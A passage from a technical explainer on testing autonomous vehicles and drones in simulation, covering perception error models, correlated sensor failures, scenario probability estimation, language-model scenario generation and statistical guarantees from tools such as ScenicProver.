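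Plotting the results against each parameter revealed three main problems, including consistent failures in the dim light of early morning. TaxiNet also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along, near where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings.

The third problem was that, under a clear sky, TaxiNet did well at noon but badly from 2 to 3 pm, even though the images were still bright. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they reran the clear-sky scenario with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

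X-Plane produced the shadow from the position of the sun and the shape of the aircraft, though the Scenic program doesn't specify one. The main advantage of rendering is that it can reveal a cause of failure the engineer never thought to include, as long as the simulator models the physics behind it. An error model would have included the shadow's effect only if someone had already measured it.

The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with the true distance and angle and repeated the runs that had failed. Every repeated run met the specification, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

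They retrained the network in several ways, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same program, with scenes spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there. Elsewhere, it did worse than the other two retrained versions. Extra images of a hard case don't always help. When the researchers enlarged the training set of the network with an 82% success rate by a fifth, using images of the crossing, and trained it further, its success rate fell to 73%. Adding the same number of general images instead raised it to 85%.

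Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The percentages depend on a program that started many runs far from the line and at a sharp angle, which is not how aircraft usually taxi. Comparisons between the versions are more informative because all were tested on the same distribution.

### Adding errors to the true values

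Giving the controller the true values amounts to assuming perfect perception. A perception error model replaces that assumption with a distribution of errors. In *CoPEM* (2022), which covers vehicles that share what they perceive, the model stands in for both the sensors and the perception software:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \mathcal{E},$$

where W is the true state of the world, $\mathcal{E}$ is the error and $\widetilde{W}$ is what the planner receives. The error can shift an object's position or remove the object from the list altogether. Its distribution depends on conditions such as distance, so that the model misses distant cars more often and places them less accurately.

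The method needs no images, and *PEM* (2023) emphasises that it works with any combination of sensors and software. If engineers fit the errors to recordings from real roads, the model also includes effects that no renderer reproduces. But the model describes only one version of the perception software, under the conditions in the recordings. TaxiNet, for example, would have needed a new error model after each round of retraining.

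The model also has to represent how long errors last. Suppose the software misses the car ahead in 10% of frames and processes ten frames per second. If these misses were independent, the probability of missing the car for a given full second would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. In practice, whatever hid the car in one frame, such as spray from a lorry, is usually still there in the next.

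*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents this with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing a car depends on whether the software missed it in the previous frame. Let that chance be 90% after a miss and 1/90 after a detection. The software still misses the car in 10% of all frames, but the probability of missing it for a given full second is now

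$$0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.039,$$

or about 4%. In the cut-in, a car 20 m ahead and 10 m/s slower requires braking at 2.5 m/s². If the system doesn't see it for one second, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required braking doubles to 5 m/s².

Treating frames as independent can also make a test too hard. Suppose each measured position of a car ahead has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If a planner calculates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, the speed error has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 / 0.1, or about 7 m/s. If every frame instead places the car 0.5 m too far away, the calculated speed is correct, but the car is always closer than its measured position. The two error models test different weaknesses, even though their errors in any single frame are similar in size.

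The 2020 paper applied its Markov chains to a vehicle that follows another car to a red light at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. In other tests, it added position errors to a pedestrian standing in the road or crossing it. Each combination was run at least 30 times because the errors were random. Thirty runs can expose a common failure, but 30 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for mileage.

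### Failures that sensors share

Many vehicles carry several kinds of sensor so that one can detect what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often the sensors fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss the car ahead in about 1% of encounters. If their failures were independent, both would miss it in about one encounter in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 1% of encounters take place in dense fog, where each sensor misses half of all cars, and that each misses 0.5% in clear air. The overall rate for each sensor is still about 1%:

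$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.005 \approx 0.01.$$

But even if the sensors fail independently within each type of weather, the probability that both miss the car is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.0025.$$

Both sensors fail in one encounter in 400, about 25 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these double failures happen in fog. If the failures are also correlated within fog, for example because the thickest patches blind both sensors, the rate could reach one in 200.

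In general, if $p_A(c)$ and $p_B(c)$ are the two sensors' failure probabilities in condition c, and failures are independent once c is known, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[p_A]\,\mathbb{E}[p_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The covariance between two sensors' error rates is positive when the same conditions make both less accurate. It can be negative if one sensor works best in the conditions where the other works worst, and assuming independence then overstates the risk that both fail at once.

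To include a shared cause such as fog in an error model, the engineer can sample it once and make both sensors' error distributions depend on the result. A simulator that renders data for both sensors from the same foggy scene produces this dependence automatically, provided it models how fog affects each sensor. It won't produce failures from causes it leaves out, such as mud covering both sensors or a faulty shared clock.

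According to the *osi3::SensorView Struct Reference* of the Open Simulation Interface (OSI), each sensor model can receive its own copy of the simulated surroundings, or one combined model can handle several sensors. Separate copies can still contain the same fog, but if each model then draws its random errors separately, any further dependence between the sensors' errors is lost. OSI's *Terms and definitions* also lists models that inject faults into sensor data. An engineer could use one to make two sensors fail together, but has to supply the probability of a joint failure.

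### How closely rendered data matches real sensors

Before a workshop in February 2026, experts from carmakers, sensor manufacturers and simulation companies assessed what OSI lacks. ASAM's *Proposal Workshop* reports that the standard is often enough for testing motion planning but does not cover some of the physics that detailed sensor models need, such as the spectrum of light reaching a camera or the raw waveform a radar receives. Companies fill these gaps with their own interfaces, which makes it harder to move a sensor model from one simulator to another.

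Another gap is feedback from the vehicle to its sensors. In a real vehicle, the control unit can request a different exposure from the camera, but ASAM's *Project Proposals* notes that OSI mainly supports communication in one direction. When a car leaves a dark tunnel on a sunny day, a real camera may overexpose several frames before its settings adjust, and the car ahead may not be visible in them. If the simulator renders every frame with an ideal exposure, the system never encounters this problem.

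ASAM expected UN rules scheduled for 2026 to require manufacturers to compare their simulation models with actual sensor hardware. The right comparison depends on what the rendered data is for. Fremont and colleagues chose their baseline dataset partly because earlier work had shown that networks trained on its Grand Theft Auto V images could detect cars well in real photographs. This is good evidence that such images are useful for training, but for testing, the system also has to fail in the simulator in the same situations as on the road.

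To find out whether a network's failures in a simulator would also occur with a real camera, engineers have to compare its results on real and rendered images scene by scene. Equal overall accuracy is not enough, because the network may fail on different scenes in each set. For example, if it misses the car in 10% of the photographs and 10% of the rendered copies, and the two groups of failures are unrelated, only one in ten of the failures found in the simulator would also occur with the real camera.

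## Where the scenarios and their probabilities come from

An engineer who builds an environment model has to choose which situations to include and how likely to make each one. Any failure rate depends on both choices. Let $w_i$ be the share of situations that belong to type i, such as cut-ins or pedestrians crossing, and let $p_i(x)$ be the probability density of the parameters x within that type. If $R_i(x)$ is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, the overall failure probability is

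$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i w_i \int R_i(x)\,p_i(x)\,dx.$$

A type of event that nobody included adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens on the road.

No single source supplies all the scenarios and their probabilities. Crash reports and traffic rules point to situations worth testing but contain little information about how often they occur. Traffic recordings show how often events occur, but they mostly cover ordinary ones. Engineers fill the gaps with their own judgement, usually expressed as ranges.

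### Ranges chosen by judgement

A failure rate measured over a range belongs to that range, as with the red-light tests in CARLA.

The cut-in example shows how much the choice matters. Its system collides when the time to collision is under 2 seconds, or g < 2v for a gap g and a speed difference v. With g uniform between 5 and 40 m and v between 0 and 10 m/s, the possible cut-ins fill a rectangle with an area of 35 × 10 = 350. Because the gap is at least 5 m, collisions need a speed difference of at least 2.5 m/s, and they take up an area of

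$$\int_{2.5}^{10} (2v - 5)\,dv = 56.25.$$

The failure rate is therefore 56.25/350, or 16.1%. If the engineer widens the range of gaps to 5–100 m, the rectangle's area grows to 950, but the area with collisions stays the same, since the system never fails at gaps above 20 m. The rate drops to 5.9%. If the engineer narrows the range to 5–20 m, the rate rises to 37.5%. The system fails in the same cut-ins in all three cases, and the rate changes only because the range includes more or fewer cut-ins without collisions.

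Engineers can also take the ranges from recordings. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) extracts the gap, relative speed and approach speed of cut-ins from everyday trips. For the riskiest tests, it proposes using the gap at the lower whisker of a box plot, with the recorded speed difference of 9 m/s. The lower whisker usually ends at the smallest gap that is not an outlier, so these tests can leave out the closest cut-ins that the drivers met.

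### Converting test results to road frequencies

Test engineers often include far more dangerous cases than traffic contains, because rare failures would otherwise take too many runs to find. The raw failure rate then describes the tests. To estimate the rate on the road, the engineer needs the test density q(x) and the exposure density p(x), and can multiply and divide by q:

$$\int R(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int R(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(x_k)\,\frac{p(x_k)}{q(x_k)},$$

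where the N test cases $x_k$ are draws from q. Each failure counts with the weight p/q, the ratio of how often the situation occurs on the road to how often it occurs in the tests. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

For example, an engineer runs 1,000 cut-ins, half of them with a gap under 15 m. The system collides in 100 of the 500 close cut-ins and 5 of the others, a raw rate of 10.5%. On the road, only 2% of cut-ins are that close. If the tests match the road within each group, the close ones have a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and the others a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimated rate on the road is

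$$\frac{100 \times 0.04 + 5 \times 1.96}{1000} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The 5 collisions at longer gaps contribute more than twice as much to this estimate as the 100 at short gaps. If chance had produced 3 of them instead, the estimate would be 1.0%, and with 8 it would be 2.0%. An engineer who wanted a more precise estimate would have to run more of the longer-gap cases.

Reweighting fails if the tests can't produce some of the situations in which real failures occur. Suppose the gaps on the road are uniform between 5 and 100 m, but the tests only include gaps up to 40 m. Every test then has a weight of 35/95, and the estimate is 16.1% × 35/95 = 5.9%, which is correct for the system above. A different system with a fault in its radar software might also collide whenever the other car pulls in 60 to 70 m ahead. Its true rate would be more than 10 percentage points higher, but the estimate would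 still be 5.9%. The untested gaps make up 63% of real cut-ins, so the tests are consistent with any true rate from 5.9% to 69%.

A few very large weights can be almost as harmful. For example, suppose a situation makes up 1% of real cut-ins but only one in 10,000 tests, and the system always collides in it. Each such test then has a weight of 100. Averaged over many campaigns of 10,000 tests, the situation contributes the correct 1% to the estimate, but the engineer runs only one campaign. That campaign has a 37% chance of missing the situation completely, which makes the contribution zero. It has another 37% chance of including the situation once, which gives the correct 1%. Otherwise, it includes the situation more than once, and the contribution is at least 2%.

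If a search tool chose the test cases, the engineer also needs the density from which the tool drew each case. This density changes during the search, and few test reports include it.

### Distributions fitted to recorded traffic

The weights also require the exposure density p(x), which engineers can only estimate. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) estimates it for cut-ins, using 2,916 examples extracted from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The paper describes each cut-in with four numbers: the speed of the car behind, the forward and sideways speeds of the car cutting in, and the distance between them.

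They estimated the joint density of all four numbers in two ways, without assuming that the numbers are independent. The first, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped bump on every recorded cut-in and averages the bumps. The second, a normalizing flow, is a neural network that learns to stretch and bend a normal distribution until it resembles the data. They then simulated a model of a human driver in cut-ins drawn from each density.

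To find enough collisions, they used importance sampling. They ran 10,000 simulations from the fitted density, selected those with the shortest times to collision, built a new test density around them and ran 10,000 more. They used the kernel method for the test density because it spreads probability widely, and a density that is too narrow leads to the two problems described above.

The flow fit the recorded cut-ins that the group had held back better, but the kernel method led to a collision probability roughly 40 times higher. The estimates differ because collisions happen in the tails of the distribution, where there are hardly any data. If the closest recorded cut-in has a gap of 8 m, and the bump that the kernel method places on it has a standard deviation of 2 m, 7% of that bump lies below 5 m, at gaps shorter than any recorded. The kernel method may therefore put too much probability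 in the tails, and the flow too little. On the most extreme held-back cut-ins, the kernel method did better when the group used up to 40% of the data, and the two methods were about equal when it used more.

De Gelder and colleagues point out that they can't tell which estimate is better without knowing the true value. A larger sample would help only slowly. If some kind of cut-in never appears among 2,916 cut-ins, we can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about one in 970 cut-ins, by the formula that RAND applied to mileage. The model also assumes that the other driver keeps a constant speed, so neither estimate covers drivers who cut in and then brake.

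Carmakers have far more data. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, analysed about 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars, in which the car ahead slowed or braked hard. They separated the distribution of each parameter from the dependence between them:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_d) = f_1(x_1) \cdots f_d(x_d)\; c(u_1, \ldots, u_d).$$

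Here $f_j$ is the density of parameter j alone, and $u_j$ is the share of events in which that parameter has a smaller value. The copula density c describes how the parameters depend on each other. It equals 1 everywhere if they are independent, as in an OpenSCENARIO XML file that gives each parameter its own distribution.

The simplest common choice, a Gaussian copula, has one correlation for each pair of parameters, so if drivers follow more closely at higher speeds, it applies the same trend at all speeds. The Mercedes-Benz group compared it with a mixture of several normal distributions and with a copula built from such a mixture, both of which can represent different patterns in different parts of the data. The mixture copula fit emergency braking best, and the ordinary mixture was slightly ahead for the other type of event. For that second type, the Gaussian copula fit much worse, assigning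 a typical recorded event about a fourteenth of the density that the ordinary mixture did.

These comparisons average over all events, so they are weak evidence about the tails. The data are also selected, because the cars sent a report only when an assistance system had detected a critical situation. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that only critical situations matter for validation and that engineers could scale the result by how often these occur. This works unless the system under test fails in a situation that the assistance systems missed or classified as harmless, because the fitted model gives such a situation zero probability.

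Even a weak correlation between parameters can make rare combinations several times more likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.24 between the offset and the depth of other cars' intrusions in fleet data. If two parameters were independent, both would be in their top 1% once in 10,000 events. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.24, this happens about once in 2,400.

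Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails, offers a way to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. Beyond a suitable threshold, many distributions have tails of approximately the same form. The probability that an event already past the threshold exceeds it by at least a further y is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If near misses are encounters with a time to collision under 2 seconds, a crash corresponds to y = 2. With σ = 0.4 seconds, one near miss in 58 ends in a crash if ξ is 0.1, but only one in about 1,000 if ξ is −0.1. An estimate of ξ from 100 near misses has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data could easily fit both.

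*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes several uses of this method. For example, Anis and colleagues used data collected by autonomous vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method estimates the crash rate of the observed traffic. To apply the result to a new driving system, engineers still need to simulate how that system would have reacted.

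### Crash reports and traffic rules

Crash reports supply the rare events that recordings lack, but their frequencies are misleading. By Bayes' rule, the density of situations among crashes is

$$p(x \mid \text{crash}) = \frac{p(x)\,\Pr(\text{crash} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{crash})}.$$

In the reweighting example, 2% of cut-ins were close, and the system collided in 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Close cut-ins would therefore account for 29% of its crashes. An engineer who used 29% as the probability of a close cut-in in a Scenic program would measure a failure rate of 6.5% instead of 1.4%. In practice, the reports also concern other drivers, and the situations in which they crashed may not be the ones difficult for the system under test.

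Traffic rules give engineers both a situation and a pass/fail criterion. A rule about red lights, for example, implies a test with an intersection, a red light and a vehicle that should stop. The tool TARGET uses a language model to translate such rules into a structured description, checks the parts and searches a map for a suitable location. The resulting tests are mostly deterministic, and the rules don't indicate how often drivers break them.

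Rules can also leave much of a test open. UN Regulation 157, for example, describes some of its tests only in words. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, BMW and its partners published a common interpretation as 15 OpenSCENARIO XML scenarios, each with a file of parameter variations.

### Language models that write scenario code

An expert needs considerable time to turn a crash report into a program by hand, so several groups have used language models instead. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with 387 reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes that companies had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They removed rear-end collisions by keyword, which left 180 reports. The language model DeepSeek then answered questions about the other road users in each report, including their number, type, position and actions.

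After merging similar reports and dropping simple ones, the group had 33 basic scenarios. For each, the software picked a matching stretch of road from a map, and DeepSeek wrote parts of an OpenSCENARIO file to fit a template. The first step removed more than half the original reports, so the tests omit the most common kind of crash in the source.

Three of the group's members checked DeepSeek's answers by hand. It correctly identified the number and type of road users in about 97% of cases each, their positions in 87.8% and their actions in 90.2%. If the errors were independent, all four answers would be right only about 75% of the time. The group corrected the errors before generating the files. All 33 files then ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. The other two had errors in the timing of other vehicles' actions. The 93.9% success rate is therefore for the language model and human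 reviewers together.

Next, the software varied speeds, paths, vehicle types, weather and obstacles to produce 4,373 files. The group tested Autoware.ai, an older version of the Autoware driving software, on 1,832 of them and counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds of these were jerky or abrupt movements, and 179 were collisions. The group traced some of the behaviours to specific faults in the code. In one case, Autoware's planning modules selected different paths, and the car never started.

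Such faults are real however rarely the situation occurs, but the proportions of collisions reported from the tests depend on the software's settings. Cars have a default speed of 6 m/s, which the software raises or lowers by up to half. It draws the friction coefficient of a rainy road from between 0.2 and 0.5, although 0.2 is closer to packed snow than to wet asphalt. Ji and colleagues report that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog and conclude that Autoware handles these conditions poorly. But if two thirds of the tests had rain or fog, a system unaffected by weather would have nearly the same percentage of its collisions in those conditions.

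Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, generated scenarios from sketches as well as text. They sampled 100 crashes from an American database of 2,538 crashes with injuries. The language model GPT-4o mini reads each crash's written summary and sketch, along with the relevant Californian traffic rules, and fills in a form with fields for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the rule that someone broke. The same model then checks every field against the evidence and revises it if necessary. Conventional software inserts the result into a Scenic template, which avoids most syntax errors because the model never writes Scenic code.

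The group compared 50 completed forms with versions written by hand. The model correctly filled in all the weather and road fields, 98% of the broken rules and 97% of the vehicles. The errors came mostly from vague legal language and unclear arrows in the sketches. The group also generated 2,000 variants of each scenario, and two people compared 20 representative samples with the original reports. For the two best-matching scenarios, more than 80% of the ratings were full matches.

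These figures cover only what is in the form, which has no field for speed. The template uses a default speed of 10 m/s, which it can vary between 8 and 12 m/s, and initial distances of 15 to 20 m. If a report doesn't make clear how two vehicles met, the software defaults to having them head towards each other, because the group considers this the riskiest arrangement. In one case, a driver fell asleep on a two-lane road and hit an oncoming car. The language model can extract all of that correctly, but the speeds in the simulation still come from the template.

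Safa and colleagues report that the variants consistently triggered the intended traffic violations when Autoware drove the ego vehicle. They list one to three types of violation for each of six scenarios, but not the share of runs in which violations occurred. At least one collision was scripted, since the scenario forced a vehicle with failed brakes into the intersection.

Work published later in 2026 focuses mainly on making the generated code more reliable. *PCASim* (2026) retrieves similar examples from recorded traffic, asks the language model the same question several times and ranks the answers by how similar they are. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) uses the model to translate a description into formal constraints and a solver to find the numerical values.

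The newest of these systems, *Chat2Scenic* (2026), builds a Scenic program one component at a time. Its developers collected more than 120 descriptions from a CARLA competition, American road-safety documents and UN vehicle regulations. They say that programs from earlier systems do not compile reliably, and that earlier work did not properly measure whether the programs match their descriptions. They report better results than those systems on both compilation and matching the descriptions.

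A program that compiles can still describe the wrong crash, and several similar answers can share the same mistake. Comparing the program with the source text catches some of these errors, but none of these checks can show whether a range such as 8 to 12 m/s reflects how people drive.

### How ScenicRules chose its scenarios and rules

*ScenicRules* combines several of these sources. It starts with a generator that produces Scenic programs from a list of manoeuvres and relative positions. With up to three other road users, the generator can produce more than a million combinations, so *ScenicRules* also needed a way to choose among them.

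The developers encoded each program as a list of attributes, such as "ego turns right, one car ahead goes straight", and measured the distance between two programs by the number of attributes that differ. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly added the program furthest from those already selected. For two cars and a pedestrian, there were 3,232 combinations with seven attributes each. After 100 selections, every remaining combination differed from a selected one in at most two attributes. They selected another 100 programs without pedestrians.

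The 27 added near-accidents come from Californian crash reports. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each program in about 30 seconds from a summary and a few examples, and most needed only minor corrections by hand.

The benchmark scores driving with 19 rules from earlier research, which range from collision avoidance to passenger comfort. The developers sorted the rules into ranked groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. Breaking a rule adds $2^m$ to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. With four rules in strict order, the penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together.

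The developers checked the ranking against human judgements about which of two trajectories was better, and it matched them in 80.9% of cases. Individual people agree with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The exact wording of a rule also affected the ranking. When the rule about staying on the correct side of the road used only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons.

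The developers then tested two driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator: a rule-based one that follows a given path and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They ran each agent 30 times on every program. The table gives the error value on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule.

| Programs | Agent | Average error value | Runs with a violation |
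|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% |
| Common, vehicles only | Neural network | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% |
| Common, with pedestrians | Neural network | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | Neural network | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% |
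| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | Neural network | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The rule-based agent had much higher error values in the near-accidents. The neural network's errors were not consistently higher there, and in near-accidents with pedestrians or cyclists its average error was lower than in the common programs. Crash reports record situations that were difficult for the vehicles involved, but a different driving system may have different weaknesses.

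The 97% violation rate is not an estimate of how often the neural network would break a rule on real trips, because a search algorithm steered the parameters towards failures and the selection method gives unusual combinations of manoeuvres the same weight as everyday ones. A run also counts as a violation even if the agent only came slightly too close to another car. To estimate a rate for real traffic, engineers would have to find out how often each of the 227 situations occurs, fit a distribution to its parameters and reweight the runs.

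## From a scenario program to a guarantee

Together, a Scenic program, a world model and a simulator define one distribution over traces. Under that distribution, the system under test has a fixed probability of meeting its specification. Engineers usually can't calculate this probability exactly, but they can get a lower bound on it from a random sample of runs. The bound requires no knowledge of the system's internals and holds however complicated the program is.

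### How many runs a bound takes

Suppose k of n independent runs meet the specification. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, looks for the success probability p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 1 − C:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-C.$$

Any lower success probability would make the result even less likely, so p is the lower bound at confidence C. The confidence describes the method. If engineers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would exceed the true success probability in at most a fraction 1 − C of the repetitions.

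If no run fails, the equation reduces to $p^n = 1 - C$, which is RAND's mileage formula with runs instead of miles. For 1,000 clean runs at 99.9% confidence,

$$p = 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 99.31\%.$$

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more runs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives the minimum number of failure-free tests as −ln(α)/p, where α is one minus the confidence and p is now the tolerable failure probability. For one failure in a million at 95% confidence, that is about 3 million runs. Raising the confidence to 99.99% only triples this number, but each tenfold reduction in the tolerable failure rate multiplies it by ten. If one failure occurs during the test, the required number rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. At 16 seconds per run, the speed of a drone simulation described below,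 3 million runs would take one computer about a year and a half.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the program. Suppose an engineer generates 100 scenes and runs each one ten times, and the scene alone decides whether the system fails. The 1,000 clean runs then contain only 100 independent results, and the bound drops from 99.31% to 93.3%. Test cases from a search tool aren't independent draws from the program either. The engineer also has to fix n in advance, because adding runs until the bound looks good enough will overstate it more often than the confidence level implies.

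Scenic makes it easy to run independent tests, provided the simulator is reset before each one. On real roads, one stretch of driving resembles the next, so test outcomes may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses road tests with isolated failures and finds that an assessor's prior doubt about independence, if strong enough, reduces confidence in the claimed failure rate to zero, however many tests the vehicle completes.

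### Contracts between components in ScenicProver

Testing the whole system as one black box makes no use of what engineers may already know about its parts, such as a proof that the braking logic is correct or a manufacturer's specification for the radar. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a tool that combines such knowledge with simulation. The environment is an ordinary Scenic program. The engineer describes the system as a set of components, each with an interface that lists the values it receives and produces. A component can be readable code or a black box, and it can contain smaller components.

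The engineer writes each contract's assumption A and guarantee G in a temporal logic for finite runs that can refer to the component's inputs and outputs and to the Scenic program's variables. A trace satisfies the contract if G holds or A doesn't, so the probability of a contract is

$$\Pr(A \Rightarrow G).$$

Runs that violate the assumption count as successes. If the assumption holds in only 20% of runs, a contract satisfied with 95% probability allows failures in up to a quarter of those runs.

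ScenicProver accepts three sources of evidence for a contract:

- **Tests.** The tool runs simulations and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The engineer writes a proof in Lean 4, a language in which software checks every step. A valid proof covers every possible trace, so the contract gets a probability of 1 whatever the distribution. Lean proofs can cover only components that use a small part of Scenic, mainly arithmetic.
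- **Assumptions.** The engineer states a probability and a confidence, and the tool accepts them.

A valid proof establishes the formula as written, which may not be what the engineer meant. Vin and colleagues explain their example `always self.speed <= (next self.speed)` as meaning that the object never accelerates, but it means that the object never slows down. Their published output for the braking system, discussed below, contains a similar slip in the definition of a filter that should return the median of three distances. As printed, one term appears twice and another is missing, so for readings of 20, 30 and 21 m the formula gives 30 m instead of 21 m. This may be only a misprint, but Lean would accept the formula.

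### Combining the evidence

Engineers can use refinement to replace a contract with a weaker one. Contract 1 refines contract 2 if its assumption is no stronger than contract 2's and its guarantee implies contract 2's. Any evidence for contract 1 then also supports contract 2, with the same probability.

Composition joins the contracts of different components into one for the larger component that contains them. If contract 1 holds with probability at least $p_1$ and contract 2 with probability at least $p_2$, they fail with probabilities of at most $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$. The probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum, so

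$$\Pr(\text{both hold}) \ge 1-(1-p_1)-(1-p_2) = p_1+p_2-1.$$

This is the union bound. It holds even if the components tend to fail together, which matters for sensors affected by the same fog. But the components' failure probabilities add up, so ten components at 99% each give a lower bound of 90%, and a hundred give a lower bound of 0%, which is useless.

Vin and colleagues also multiply the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Two results at 99.9% confidence give 0.999² = 99.8001%. Without independence, the union bound still guarantees 99.8%, so assuming independence makes almost no difference here. A mistake in the environment model matters much more, because neither calculation accounts for it and it affects all the simulated evidence at once.

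The tool's new operator, the weak merge, combines two contracts for the same component that apply under different conditions. Suppose an engineer has proved that a perception system is accurate in dry weather and wants to test it in the rain. If $A_1$ is the condition of dry weather, the probability for the merged contract is

$$p_1\Pr(A_1) + p_2\,\bigl(1-\Pr(A_1)\bigr).$$

With a proof, $p_1$ is 1. The tool can read the weather from the opening scene, so it counts each dry scene as a success and simulates only the wet ones. The merged contract ensures only that one of the two guarantees holds, so the method works best when both guarantees are the same.

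### Emergency braking

In the first case study, a car has to stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and the filter passes on the median. A safety filter in the control system brakes fully if the car gets too close. Each simulated sensor takes the true distance and adds an error, rather than processing images or echoes. The radar sometimes reads too high if the car in front is narrow, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera has a small random error.

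Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m when the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in good weather. These are the sensors' rated conditions. The median of the three readings is within 0.1 m of the truth if two of them are, so the perception system needs no testing in the 35% of scenes where both conditions hold.

The group proved in Lean that the safety filter always commands full braking when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car as specified with at least 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence. A further proof, which they call highly non-trivial, derives the 5 m guarantee from all these parts.

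After 8 hours of simulation, the bound for perception was 95.59%, and the bound for the whole car was 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. The baseline reached 91.55% in the same time. Vin and colleagues report that ScenicProver achieved more in 15 minutes than the baseline did in 8 hours. They describe the baseline as testing the system as a whole, but according to their output, it too combines a tested perception system, at 92.55%, with the same assumed actuator, at 99%.

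The published counts raise doubts about this comparison. In the baseline, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%) across all conditions. In the other analysis, it failed in 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%) outside the rated conditions. If it never fails inside them, as the group assumes, its failure rate across all conditions should be about 3.6%. The baseline rate is more than five standard errors higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the simulated sensors are sometimes less accurate than assumed within their rated conditions, or the two experiments differed in some other way. The 95.59% reported as guaranteed for perception is higher than the 93.9% that the baseline measured directly.

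These counts also leave out 559 baseline runs that the tool lists as rejected without giving a reason. If Scenic discarded them because of something that happened during the run, the distribution of the remaining runs may depend on the system under test, as in the earlier example of the car that brakes early. Perception's success rate over all 4,153 baseline runs could be between 81% and 95%, depending on how the rejected runs are counted.

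The contract for the whole car also assumes that the car starts from a standstill and that the car in front never slows down faster than the system can at full braking. If the car in front hits a wall and stops dead, the run counts as a success under the contract, whatever happens next.

Each percentage point taken off the assumed 99% for the brakes lowers the bound for the car by one point, so if the true figure were 97%, the bound would be 92.59%. To justify 99% at 99.9% confidence, engineers would need 688 braking tests without a failure, each as long as a simulated run. The composition rule also requires all the evidence to concern the same distribution. Tests on a dry track would support a different contract, so the engineers would have to match the Scenic program's mix of speeds and weather.

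### A drone in the wind

In the second case study, a drone simulated in AirSim flies along a wall and has to stay more than 1 m from both the wall and the ground. Whenever it is far from either surface, it also has to get closer, so it can't satisfy the contract by flying away. It estimates its position from satellite navigation and the apparent movement of the ground in its camera images. As in the braking example, the simulated estimators add errors to the true position.

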